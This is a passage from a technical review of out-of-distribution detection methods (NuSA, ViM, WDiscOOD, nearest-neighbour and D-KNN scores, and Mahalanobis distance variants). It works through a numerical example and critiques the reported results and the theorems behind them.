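Cook and colleagues designed NuSA as part of training, not as a score for networks that are already trained. They add the ratio, summed over all fully connected layers, to the training loss. Minimising this loss lowers the ratio for training inputs and so moves them into the null spaces. As printed, the loss therefore pushes training inputs towards the low ratios that mark outliers in their test procedure.

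They tested NuSA on a small network with one hidden layer, which took its inputs from a WideResNet. For each of the 252 ways to choose five CIFAR-10 classes, they trained the small network on those five and treated the other five as unknown. NuSA outperformed several dedicated outlier detectors but not nearest-neighbour distance. The WideResNet had already learned to distinguish all ten classes, which probably made the "unknown" classes easier to detect than truly new ones.

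### ViM and the residual as an extra logit

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines a PCA residual with the logits by treating the residual as evidence for an additional class. Wang and colleagues measure features from the point $o = -W^\dagger b$, which absorbs the biases. They take the leading $k$ eigenvectors of the matrix of second moments about that point. If $x = z - o$ and $R$ contains the remaining eigenvectors, the residual is $\|R^\top x\|$ and the virtual logit is

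$$\ell_0 = \alpha\,\|R^\top x\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{mean maximum logit over training inputs}}{\text{mean residual over training inputs}} .$$

The constant $\alpha$ puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. Without it, a small residual would have no effect after the softmax. ViM is the softmax probability of the virtual class:

$$\text{ViM}(z) = \frac{e^{\ell_0}}{e^{\ell_0} + \sum_c e^{\ell_c}} .$$

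A strictly increasing transformation turns this probability into $\ell_0 - \log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}$, which ranks inputs the same way. ViM is therefore the scaled residual plus the energy score. An input can look unfamiliar because its residual is large, its logits are small, or both.

In the example with two components kept, the mean residual is 0.08 and the mean maximum logit is 4, so $\alpha$ is about 50. B's transformed score is 46, far above the threshold of about 6. A scores −0.8 and is accepted as ID, although energy alone flags it. Scaling by $\alpha$ matches the two terms' averages but not their spreads. Here the virtual logit has a standard deviation of 3 among ID inputs, compared with 1 for the logit term, so A's small logits have little effect on the result.

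The balance changes when the residual subspace has many dimensions, because the length of a vector with many independent components varies little relative to its average. Suppose the example had 100 directions like $z_3$, and A and B were ordinary in all of them except for B's step of 1 along one. Then $\alpha$ would be about 4 and the threshold about 1.7. A would score 3.2 and be easy to detect. B would score just under 1.7 and be narrowly missed, although the residual alone would still flag it.

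ViM also depends on how far OOD features extend into the residual subspace. For BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report an average residual of 8.16 for textures and 4.65 for the nature photographs of iNaturalist, the lowest average among their four OOD datasets. Using the residual alone as the score gave an AUROC of 97.66% on textures and 76.76% on iNaturalist. They acknowledge that ViM gains less where residuals are small.

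### Directions that the classifier barely uses

The exact null space leaves out directions that change the logits only slightly. Zöngür and colleagues include them by using the singular value decomposition $W = USV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular feature directions $v_i$, and the singular value $s_i$ is the length of the change in the logits when features move one unit along $v_i$. The first $k$ directions give the decisive component of a feature vector and the others the insignificant component:

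$$z_{\text{dec}} = \sum_{i\le k} v_i\,(v_i\cdot z), \qquad z_{\text{ins}} = z - z_{\text{dec}} .$$

The score for the insignificant component is $-\log(1-\bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is the component's average cosine similarity to the most similar insignificant components from a tenth of the training set. Zöngür and colleagues raise this score to a power chosen on validation data, then multiply the result by an energy score computed from the decisive component. Before computing the energy, they apply "activation shaping", which rescales or prunes activations to make ID and OOD inputs easier to separate.

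In the example, $z_1$ is decisive, and every direction in the plane of $z_2$ and $z_3$ has singular value zero. The decomposition cannot rank $z_2$ and $z_3$ because $W$ contains no information about how the training features vary. The score also uses cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. The insignificant components of B and D, $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 0, 0.1)$, therefore receive the same score, so any threshold that flags B also flags D.

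Directions that the classifier barely uses can have high variance in real networks too. One example is $p = W^\dagger\mathbf{1}$. If the logits can all shift equally, moving the features along $p$ adds the same amount to each logit and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Zöngür and colleagues found that $p$ aligned almost perfectly with the singular vector with the smallest nonzero singular value. It also aligned with many high-variance eigenvectors of the feature covariance, especially the one with the most variance. So PCA would put most of $p$ in the principal subspace, while the singular value decomposition puts it among the insignificant directions.

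They then applied the same cosine score to four subspaces of this network. For the PCA versions, they kept 512 components, which contain 95% of the variance.

| Subspace used for the cosine score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PCA residual | 64.10% | 71.55% |
| PCA residual with $p$ included | 65.68% | 90.62% |
| Null space of the classifier | 66.43% | 92.20% |
| Insignificant singular directions | 67.51% | 92.74% |

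Including $p$ made a much larger difference on far-OOD data than any of the other changes. Zöngür and colleagues take this to show that low variance and low influence on the classifier are different properties, which the alignment of $p$ already demonstrates. The table is weaker evidence about PCA reconstruction error, because that score measures the residual's length, which the cosine discards. Length might even explain the jump, because if features share a large component along $p$, including it makes the cosine depend on the length of the rest of the residual relative to that component.

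### Whitening before dividing the space

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of wide directions hiding narrow ones by rescaling the features before they divide the space. Their score, WDiscOOD, starts by whitening with the within-class covariance:

$$x = \Sigma_W^{-1/2}z .$$

After whitening, the features have a within-class variance of 1 in every direction. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the directions with the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. Let $Q$ be an orthonormal basis for the top $k$ of them, $m_c$ the whitened mean of class $c$, and $m$ the whitened overall mean. Chen and colleagues measure one distance in each subspace and add them:

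$$s(z) = \min_c\|Q^\top(x-m_c)\| + \alpha\,\|(I-QQ^\top)(x-m)\| .$$

They negate this sum, so high values indicate familiar inputs. The first term uses class means because the classes are far apart in the discriminant subspace. In the residual subspace, the class means nearly coincide, so the distance from the overall mean is enough.

Whitening turns $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ into $(z_1, z_2/2, 10z_3)$ in the example. The discriminant subspace is the $z_1$ axis, so the residual subspace contains both $z_2$ and $z_3$, as it does for NuSA. This time B stands out:

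| Input | Discriminant distance | Residual distance | Sum with $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $(0.5, 2, 0)$ | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| B $(4, 0, 1)$ | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C $(9, 0, 0)$ | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D $(4, 0, 0.1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold | | | 3.65 |

WDiscOOD flags A, B and C and accepts D, as Mahalanobis distance does. If the discriminant subspace contains all the differences between class means, the sum of the two squared distances is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. WDiscOOD instead adds the unsquared distances and multiplies the residual distance by a weight $\alpha$, which Chen and colleagues set to 5 for a ResNet-50 and 1 for ViT-B/16.

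In an ablation of WDiscOOD, removing whitening, and with it the variance weights, raised the average FPR95 from 49.86% to 74.56% for the ResNet-50 and from 26.49% to 32.21% for ViT-B/16.

They also compared their residual term alone with ViM's PCA residual, and theirs had a higher AUROC, 86.56% against 84.01% on the ResNet-50. They credit the choice of subspace. However, their residual is also whitened and ViM's is not, so the improvement could come from the subspace, the whitening, or both.

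### How many directions to keep

All of these divisions need a cutoff, except an exact null space. One choice, based on the number of classes $C$, is to keep $C-1$ or $C$ principal directions. Guan and colleagues instead kept about 90% of the "feature signal", which took 256 directions for ResNet-50 but 9 for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 directions for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for smaller ones. When there are fewer features than classes, they recommend keeping between one-third and two-thirds as many directions as there are features. Zöngür and colleagues choose the cutoff that makes the decisive and insignificant components about equally long on average.

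None of these rules chooses directions by how OOD inputs differ from ID inputs, so keeping a high share of the variance can still put the cutoff in the wrong place. Suppose the numerical example had 100 more directions, each with variance 1 and no relation to the classes. The total variance would be 121. Keeping 95% of it would take $z_1$, $z_2$ and 94 of the new directions, leaving $z_3$ and the other six new directions in the residual subspace. The squared residual would average 6 for ID inputs and 7 for inputs displaced like B, and the threshold would be about 12.6. Even keeping 99% would leave one new direction in the residual, which is enough for the score to miss B.

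Published scores look less sensitive to the cutoff than this. Wang and colleagues found that ViM's performance changed little over a wide range of cutoffs, and Guan and colleagues saw only a slow decline when they kept as little as 70% of the signal. Both scores also use the logits, which can mask changes in the residual. OOD images may also deviate along many directions at once, so moving a few directions across the cutoff makes little difference.

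The cutoff may still help explain why the plain residual worked well on some datasets for Wang and colleagues but poorly for Guan and colleagues. Keeping 256 directions leaves far more directions of moderate variance in the residual than keeping 1,000 does. The two groups also used different networks, so this explanation would need to be tested by comparing both cutoffs on the same network.

### Distance to the nearest training features

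A nearest-neighbour score needs no subspace at all. It is the Euclidean distance from a feature vector to its $k$-th nearest training feature $n_k$:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(z) = \|z-n_k\| .$$

Distance to the class mean misses B because it also counts ordinary variation along $z_2$. An input's nearest neighbour can have similar $z_1$ and $z_2$ values, so variation in those directions need not add to the distance between them. With 5,000 training points per class, an ID input near the class mean typically has a neighbour about 0.05 away. B's nearest neighbour would be about 0.8 away, since hardly any training point has a $z_3$ above 0.3. Few ID inputs are that far from their nearest neighbour, so nearest-neighbour distance would flag B.

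This requires training points that are dense in every wide direction, which becomes impossible as the number of directions grows. With the 100 extra directions of variance 1, the average squared distance between two members of the same class is 210, and even the nearest of 5,000 training points would usually be more than 10 away. B's step along $z_3$ adds about 1 to a squared distance of more than 100. Ordinary differences between ID inputs change that distance by much more, so the score would miss B even though no training point is close to it along $z_3$.

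### D-KNN

D-KNN (dual-space KNN) looks for neighbours in the principal and residual subspaces separately. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, describe the following procedure:

1. Scale every feature vector to length 1, compute the mean $\mu$ of the training vectors, and divide the space using PCA.
2. Project each centred vector onto one subspace, add $\mu$ back, and scale the result to length 1 again. Doing this for both subspaces gives a principal view and a residual view of each input.
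3. In each view, compute the distance to the $k$-th nearest training vector.
4. Subtract the mean of the training vectors' own neighbour distances and divide by their standard deviation, then average the two standardised scores.

For CIFAR-10, the principal subspace has $C-1 = 9$ dimensions. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it contains 95% of the variance.

Separating the views can remove the problem of the 100 extra directions. If PCA puts all of them in the principal subspace, they no longer contribute to the residual distance, and training points are dense along the single remaining direction. Standardising then gives a small but unusual residual distance as much influence as a large principal distance.

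The second scaling step can undo this. In the numerical example, the mean is at the origin, so scaling the residual component to length 1 discards its length. With two principal components, the residual view of B is $(0, 0, 1)$, the same as for D and every training point with positive $z_3$. B's principal view is also ordinary, so D-KNN accepts it. In networks whose activations are never negative, the mean is usually far from the origin. Adding the mean back before scaling then preserves information about the residual's length, because a longer residual turns the vector further from $\mu$.

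Peng and colleagues motivate the method with $\rho$, the ratio of the variance in the principal subspace to that in the residual subspace. They argue that as neural collapse increases $\rho$, ordinary nearest-neighbour distance stops detecting residual movement, because the movement is tiny compared with the length of the features. But the score compares a displacement with the spacing between neighbouring features, not with their length. In the original three-feature example, $\rho$ is 2,100 with two components kept, and the nearest-neighbour score still flags B. Full collapse would make detection easier, because ID inputs would lie very close to their neighbours. Residual movement is hard to detect when features vary widely within a class in the principal subspace. $\rho$ does not isolate this variation, because it also includes differences between classes.

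The reported values of $\rho$ do not match the cutoffs either. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Peng and colleagues give $\rho = 490$, which means 99.8% of the variance is in the principal subspace. A cutoff at 95% would normally give a ratio near 19, so they probably used a different cutoff for this analysis.

On that WideResNet, D-KNN reduced the share of handwritten digits (MNIST) that the detector accepted from 31.3% to 2.3%. Energy accepted only 0.01% of the same digits, so the digits' features must also have moved in directions that change the logits. Peng and colleagues nevertheless present the D-KNN result as a fix for existing scores' failure to reject simple images. On a DenseNet, ordinary nearest-neighbour distance accepted 1.6% of the digits, compared with 5.5% for D-KNN.

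The best balance between the views is also unclear. Peng and colleagues report that weights of 0.5 to 0.7 worked best on ImageNet and interpret this as a shift towards the residual view, but in their formula the weight multiplies the principal score.

### What D-KNN's separability theorem requires

Peng and colleagues also claim that under ideal neural collapse D-KNN's detection error falls to zero. Let ID inputs have a mean score of $m_{\text{in}}$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, and assume that the mean OOD score is higher by at least a fixed gap $\Delta > 0$. After standardisation, the ID mean is 0 and the OOD mean is at least $\Delta/\sigma_{\text{in}}$. The proof puts the threshold halfway, at $\Delta/(2\sigma_{\text{in}})$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable can stray far from its mean, then gives

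$$P(\text{ID input flagged}) \le \frac{4\sigma_{\text{in}}^2}{\Delta^2} ,$$

and the bound goes to zero as $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ does.

This limits false alarms but not missed OOD inputs. Suppose nine out of ten OOD inputs score exactly $m_{\text{in}}$ and the tenth scores $10\Delta$ higher. The average gap is $\Delta$, as the theorem requires, but the detector misses 90% of OOD inputs no matter how tightly the ID scores cluster. A complete proof would also need to limit the spread of the OOD scores. If their standard deviation is $\sigma_{\text{out}}$, then by the same inequality the detector misses at most a fraction $4\sigma_{\text{out}}^2/\Delta^2$ of OOD inputs.

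The result also does not depend on standardisation. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number does not change the ranking of inputs by any single score, so an unstandardised score with its threshold at $m_{\text{in}} + \Delta/2$ makes the same errors. The theorem applies to ordinary nearest-neighbour distance whenever its scores meet the assumptions. Standardisation matters only when D-KNN adds the two views, because it determines how much each contributes. But it relies on distances between training vectors, and new ID inputs may lie further from their neighbours than training inputs do.

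The fixed gap is the strongest assumption. Neural collapse describes the features of training inputs and does not prevent OOD features from collapsing with them. If the gap shrinks in proportion to the ID spread, so that $\Delta = 3\sigma_{\text{in}}$ throughout training, the bound on false alarms stays at 44%. If OOD inputs lie closer to the training features than ID test inputs do, the gap is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee.

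## When does inverse-variance weighting mislead?

Mahalanobis distance flags input B because it multiplies a squared step along $z_3$ by 100. The same weighting can make detection worse when an unfamiliar input differs from the training data in only a few of many directions, when the estimates of small variances are poor, when outliers among the training features inflate those estimates, or when the classes don't share a covariance matrix. Each problem has a remedy, but most remedies make the score less sensitive to inputs like B.

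### Dilution across many directions

A shift of $\delta$ standard deviations along one direction adds $\delta^2$ to the average squared distance. With $m$ Gaussian features, this addition has to stand out against an ordinary standard deviation of $\sqrt{2m}$. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector flags the shifted input half the time when

$$\delta \approx \sqrt{1.645\sqrt{2m}}$$

for large $m$. The required shift is about 2.4 standard deviations with 3 features, 7.4 with 512 and 10.3 with the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. An input like B, ten standard deviations out in one direction, would be close to a coin toss on that network.

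*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports dilution in a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Along the 120 eigenvectors with the most variance, CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger terms than CIFAR-100 test images. Along the remaining eigenvectors, the two sets had similar terms, which made up much of the total. The AUROC was 74.98%.

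Kamoi and Kobayashi found that low-variance directions detected house numbers best, but Ren and colleagues found the reverse when they computed partial Mahalanobis distances on their own data. Using only the highest-variance directions, they saw AUROC rise to 79.72% at 76 directions and fall as they added more. AUROC also fell as they removed more of the highest-variance directions and kept the rest. The marginal distance, which ignores class labels, reached an AUROC of only 52.88%.

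### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Their remedy subtracts the marginal distance $M_0$ from the distance $M_k$ to each class mean:

$$\text{RMD}(z) = \min_k M_k(z) - M_0(z) .$$

A high relative distance indicates an unfamiliar input. For the CIFAR-100 network, using this distance raised AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%, slightly above the best partial distance. It also doesn't require choosing a cutoff.

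The subtraction cancels the terms that the two distances share and leaves at most $C-1$ for $C$ classes. In the numerical example, only the $z_1$ term remains:

| Input | Distance to the nearest class mean | Marginal distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $(0.5, 2, 0)$ | 13.25 | 1.01 | 12.2 |
| B $(4, 0, 1)$ | 100 | 100.94 | −0.94 |
| C $(9, 0, 0)$ | 25 | 4.76 | 20.2 |
| D $(4, 0, 0.1)$ | 1 | 1.94 | −0.94 |
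| Class mean $(4, 0, 0)$ | 0 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| Threshold | 7.81 | 7.05 | 2.84 |

The relative distance flags A and C but gives B the same value as a class mean. About 81% of ID inputs score as more anomalous than B.

The remaining coordinates carry the same information as the differences between the logits of the generative classifier that Lee and colleagues derived from shared-covariance Gaussians. Relative Mahalanobis distance therefore cannot detect movement that leaves all those differences unchanged, a limitation similar to that of a logit-based score. It still improves on maximum softmax probability for inputs like C, because it grows when an input overshoots its class mean.

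Ren and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulation that builds in this choice. They drew two classes in 1,024 dimensions, with means of −1 and 1 along the first axis and a standard deviation of 0.25 along every axis. The OOD inputs had means of −3 and 3 along the first axis, eight standard deviations beyond the classes. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 83.13%, almost exactly the value expected from dilution, and relative distance reached 100%. If the OOD inputs had instead been eight standard deviations from the classes along any other axis, Mahalanobis distance would have done just as well, but relative distance would have been at chance.

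*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) connects the relative distance to Bayesian models that allow for unseen classes. A simple case shows why the connection is plausible. Suppose the means of new classes follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma_B$, and members of each new class follow a Gaussian around its mean with covariance $\Sigma_W$. An input from an unseen class then follows a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma_B + \Sigma_W = \Sigma_T$, the same Gaussian that defines $M_0$. The relative distance thus compares the hypothesis that an input belongs to a known class with the hypothesis that it belongs to a new class of the same general kind. This comparison suits near-OOD data, but it cannot flag B, which is about equally improbable under both hypotheses.

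Experiments with pre-trained networks show when the subtraction pays off. Ren and colleagues tested a vision transformer on CIFAR images and BERT, a language model, on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant:

| Network | ID data | OOD data | Mahalanobis AUROC | Relative AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pre-trained only | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% |
| ViT, fine-tuned on the ID data | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% |
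| BERT, pre-trained only | CLINC | requests outside its categories | 75.48% | 91.98% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the ID data | CLINC | requests outside its categories | 97.92% | 97.62% |

Fine-tuning removed the advantage. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning deletes features unrelated to the classes, leaving little to subtract. The other directions may also have become informative, in which case subtracting their contribution discards evidence.

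Dilution can get worse as a classifier improves. In a network that classifies bacteria from short stretches of DNA, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance peaked at 66.19% after 50,000 training steps and fell to 53.10% after 500,000, although test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with accuracy and ended at 68.98%.

### Estimation error in small eigenvalues

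So far the covariance matrix has been exact, but a detector has to estimate it. Suppose 2,000 features all have a true variance of 1 and the detector has 5,000 training inputs. Random-matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of the estimated matrix will range from about 0.14 to 2.7. The small eigenvalues correspond to directions in which these particular inputs happen to vary little. New inputs still have a variance of 1 in those directions, so the term for the smallest eigenvalue averages about 7 instead of 1.

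*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) simulated this case. Test inputs from the training distribution lay much farther from the fitted Gaussian than the training inputs did. To stand out from ordinary test data, an input had to be at a distance of more than 62 when there were 5,000 training inputs, and more than 50 when there were 20,000.

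Setting the threshold on held-out ID inputs prevents the false alarms that this gap would cause, but the noise in the weights still costs detection power. For $d$ Gaussian features and $n$ training inputs, both large, estimation multiplies the average effect of a shift by $1/(1-d/n)$ and the standard deviation of ID scores by $(1-d/n)^{-3/2}$. The separation between ID and OOD inputs, measured in standard deviations, therefore shrinks by a factor of

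$$\sqrt{1-d/n} .$$

With 2,000 features, this factor is 0.77 for 5,000 training inputs and 0.98 for 50,000. It falls to zero at $d = n$. In a simulation by Maciejewski and colleagues with 2,000 features and two classes of 1,000 training inputs each, Mahalanobis distance was indeed at chance. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of training points around an input with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%. The simulation favours the local outlier factor because the features have equal variance in every direction, so Euclidean distances need no weighting.

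Estimation error is easy to confuse with dilution. In another simulation, Maciejewski and colleagues shifted OOD inputs by eight standard deviations in 2,000 dimensions and measured the separation with a t-statistic, which rose from 39 with 5,000 training inputs to 154 with 50,000. But the test sets were as large as the training sets, and a t-statistic grows with the number of test inputs even if the two distributions stay the same. The formulas above reproduce both t-statistics and give corresponding AUROCs of about 71% and 75%. An exact covariance matrix would raise the AUROC only to 76%, so most of the difficulty came from dilution, which more training data cannot reduce.

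### Shrinkage and truncation

Ridge shrinkage adds a constant $\varepsilon$ to every eigenvalue before inverting the matrix, which prevents any weight from exceeding $1/\varepsilon$. Truncation drops the terms for small eigenvalues altogether. The table applies a ridge of 1 to the numerical example, which changes the variances from 1, 4 and 0.01 to 2, 5 and 1.01, and compares it with dropping $z_3$:

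| Input | No correction | Ridge of 1 | $z_3$ dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $(0.5, 2, 0)$ | 13.25 | 6.93 | 13.25 |
| B $(4, 0, 1)$ | 100 | 0.99 | 0 |
| C $(9, 0, 0)$ | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| D $(4, 0, 0.1)$ | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Threshold | 7.81 | 3.96 | 5.99 |

Both corrections keep A and C above the threshold but put B below it. As the ridge grows, the ranking of inputs approaches the ranking by Euclidean distance.

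A ridge of 1 is very large next to a variance of 0.01, but automatic rules can have a similar effect. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) considers classifiers of user requests with five examples per class, far too few for a reliable covariance matrix. One of its corrections averages the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

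$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I .$$

The average variance in the example is 1.67, so $\alpha = 0.1$ raises the variance of $z_3$ from 0.01 to 0.18. B's squared distance drops from 100 to 5.7, just below the new threshold of about 6.1.

The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses $\alpha$ to minimise the expected squared error of the whole matrix. This criterion gives an error of 0.17 the same weight in a variance of 0.01 as in a variance of 4, although the error divides B's distance by about 18 in the first case and would hardly affect a step along $z_2$ in the second. With three features and thousands of training inputs, Ledoit–Wolf would choose an $\alpha$ close to zero, and B's distance would stay large. The risk is greatest when data are scarce, which is also when shrinkage is most needed.

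*ReMaD* (2026) uses truncation, on the grounds that features with tiny eigenvalues add noise. It keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, or 95% if the variance is spread over a long tail of directions. In the numerical example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ account for more than 99% of the variance, so this rule would drop $z_3$. The software library `detectors` regularises much less by default. Its relative Mahalanobis detector uses the ordinary covariance estimate with a regularisation constant of $10^{-6}$, and offers Ledoit–Wolf and several other estimators as options. Adding this constant to each variance would change B's distance only from 100 to 99.99.

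You can't tell from the eigenvalues alone whether a small variance along a direction reflects a real regularity of the training data or a chance pattern in a small sample. If the variance of held-out ID inputs along that direction is as small as the training estimate, the regularity is probably real and there is little reason to apply shrinkage there.

### How much do verdicts depend on the reference data?

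Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, study how finite reference data affects the scores of individual inputs. They keep an input fixed, resample the reference data with replacement 200 times within each class, and recompute the input's score each time. The standard deviation of these scores is the input's "verdict instability". An input whose score lies within a few standard deviations of the threshold is likely to cross it under a new reference sample.

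Their detector uses the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, plus a penalty for inputs unusually close to the overall mean. It does not invert a covariance matrix. If $u$ is the direction from the mean of class $c$ to the input, $\Sigma_c$ the covariance of that class and $n_c$ the number of its reference inputs, the distance term has an instability of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{u^\top \Sigma_c\, u}{n_c}} .$$

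This is because resampling moves the class mean slightly, and to first order only movement towards or away from the input changes the distance. With 5,000 inputs per class in the numerical example, the instability is 0.014 for C, which lies along $z_1$, and 0.0014 for B, which lies along $z_3$. B's Euclidean score is more stable than C's but still wrong, because B's distance of 1 is well below the threshold.

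With the penalty included, the formula explained 82% to 97% of the variation in measured instability on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and DermaMNIST (skin-lesion images). The number of images in each class matters a great deal when classes differ in size. In DermaMNIST, this number ranges from 80 to 4,693, and replacing it with the average across classes reduced the variation explained from 92% to 28%.

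Lee and Kang also found that OOD features were displaced from their class means along more directions than in-distribution features. They calculated the share of each input's squared displacement that falls along each eigenvector, and from those shares an effective number of directions. With features from DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer, this number was 36.5 for CIFAR-100 test images and between 50 and 76 for unrelated datasets. With DermaMNIST as the in-distribution dataset, it rose from 8.5 to between 35 and 76. Inputs farther from their class mean also tended to lie in directions with less variance, with correlations across all inputs of −0.31 for CIFAR-100, −0.22 for ImageNet and −0.83 for DermaMNIST.

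For the natural-image datasets, the displacements of far-OOD inputs are less concentrated in high-variance directions than those of ID inputs. Lee and Kang's summary, that far-OOD inputs lie along low-variance directions, is less accurate for these datasets. The effective number at most doubles there, whereas a completely random direction in the 768-dimensional feature space would have one of about 257.

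Lee and Kang then removed the inputs that a score ranked as most unfamiliar and measured how unstable the verdicts on the rest were. When they ranked inputs by Mahalanobis distance, the remaining verdicts were less stable than after random removal, by 3.9% on CIFAR-100 and 13.1% on DermaMNIST. An OOD score is therefore a poor guide to which verdicts a new reference sample would overturn. But, as they acknowledge, they measured the instability of the Euclidean detector's verdicts, so the result does not show how stable Mahalanobis verdicts are.

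A similar calculation for Mahalanobis distance gives a different formula. With Gaussian features and many more reference inputs than features, resampling changes a squared distance $M$ by a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2M^2}{N} + \frac{4M}{n_c}} ,$$

where $N$ is the total number of reference inputs. The direction of the input has no effect beyond its effect on $M$. For B, with $N = 10{,}000$, the standard deviation is 1.4, which poses no threat to a score of 100. Small variances are thus no harder to estimate than large ones, in relative terms, as long as data are plentiful. They become unreliable when the number of features is an appreciable fraction of the number of inputs.

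### Outliers in the training features

More data does not help if some training features are unusual. Suppose one training input in a hundred has a $z_3$ of 5 or −5, perhaps because the images are corrupted. The variance along $z_3$ rises from 0.01 to 0.26, and B's squared distance falls from 100 to 3.8. The detector now accepts B because of a few inputs that resemble neither B nor the rest of the training data.

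The standard statistical remedy for outliers is a robust estimator, such as the minimum covariance determinant method, which fits the covariance matrix to the most compact subset of the data. Maciejewski and colleagues found that in high dimensions this method widened the gap between training and test distances, even with more than five times as many inputs as features. It protected against outliers but increased estimation error.

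Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, leave the training data alone and instead adjust the covariance matrix for each new input. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Scale all feature vectors to length 1 and compute the class means $\mu_k$ and the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$.
2. Project the new feature vector $z$ onto the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_W$ with the smallest eigenvalues, which gives its residual component $r$.
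3. Replace $\Sigma_W$ with $\Sigma_W - rr^\top$.
4. Compute the distance to the nearest class mean with the inverse of the new matrix.

If outliers have inflated the variance in the direction of an OOD input, reducing it there should increase the input's distance. Guo and colleagues make this change only in the residual subspace to preserve the main structure of the training data.

The algebra does not support this explanation. With $\delta = z - \mu_k$ and $p = r^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}r$, the calibrated squared distance is

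$$\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta + \frac{(\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}r)^2}{1-p} .$$

The correction increases the distance only if $p$ is less than 1. Guo and colleagues report values of $p$ far above 1 for ImageNet networks. At those values, the correction is negative and reduces the distance. The new matrix also assigns a negative variance to some direction, so it is no longer a covariance matrix. They are aware of this and give a condition under which the squared distance remains non-negative.

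When $p$ is large, the correction removes nearly all of the displacement parallel to $r$, measured in standard deviations, and keeps the perpendicular part. To illustrate, we can skip the scaling step, add a fourth feature with the same variance as $z_3$ to the numerical example, and set $z_3 = 2$ instead of 0 in both class means. An input at $(4, 0, 3, 0)$ is ten standard deviations from the first class's mean, and calibration reduces its squared distance from 100 to about zero. An input at $(4, 0, 2, 1)$ is equally far away, but its squared distance only drops to 80. The calibrated score is therefore much more sensitive to the direction of the residual component than to its length.

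That may still be useful, since residual length could vary a lot among ID inputs. Overall, the calibrated score was much better than ordinary Mahalanobis distance on three of the four networks in the ablation. The middle column shows how much of the improvement came before calibration:

| Network and ID data | Ordinary Mahalanobis AUROC | With scaled features | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.90% | 95.19% | 96.83% |
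| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.56% | 89.47% | 92.38% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 68.36% | 82.49% | 87.43% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 94.27% | 92.51% | 94.27% |

Scaling the features to unit length accounts for most of the gain on the DenseNets and the ResNet-50. Adding only the subtraction, without restricting it to the residual subspace or switching to the within-class matrix, changed AUROC by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. The ablation has no row with scaled features and the within-class matrix but no subtraction, so the subtraction's contribution remains uncertain. The comparisons also vary the score and not the number of outliers, so they cannot show that outliers caused the original problem.

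Dividing by the variance brought no benefit on the ResNet-50. Euclidean distance with scaled features and no calibration reached an AUROC of 87.79% and an FPR95 of 46.2%, compared with 87.43% and 51.8% for the full method. Dividing by the variance did help on a DINO transformer, where Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 91.57% and Euclidean distance reached 88.10%.

Calibration also improved near-OOD detection with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It raised the average AUROC from 68.78% to 79.83% for Mahalanobis distance and from 84.71% to 85.48% for relative Mahalanobis distance. Calibrated Mahalanobis distance still performed worse than the uncalibrated relative distance. Calibration increased the time to score 10,000 images only from 222 to 236 seconds, because extracting the features takes most of the time.

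### Classes with different shapes

A shared covariance matrix averages the class covariances, weighted by class size, and may describe none of the classes well. Suppose the variance along $z_3$ is 0.0001 in the first class of the numerical example and 0.0199 in the second. The average is still 0.01, so the shared-covariance distances of the four test inputs do not change. But D is now ten standard deviations from the first class's mean, and the detector still accepts it with a score of 1. The threshold of 7.81 also produces uneven errors on ID inputs, flagging about 12% of the second class and 2% of the first.

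Giving each class its own matrix solves this problem, but each matrix is then estimated from far fewer inputs. Inputs can also appear close to a class with large variances even when they don't belong to it, because the distance divides by those variances. A Gaussian density compensates with a term for the determinant of the covariance matrix, but comparing distances alone omits that term.

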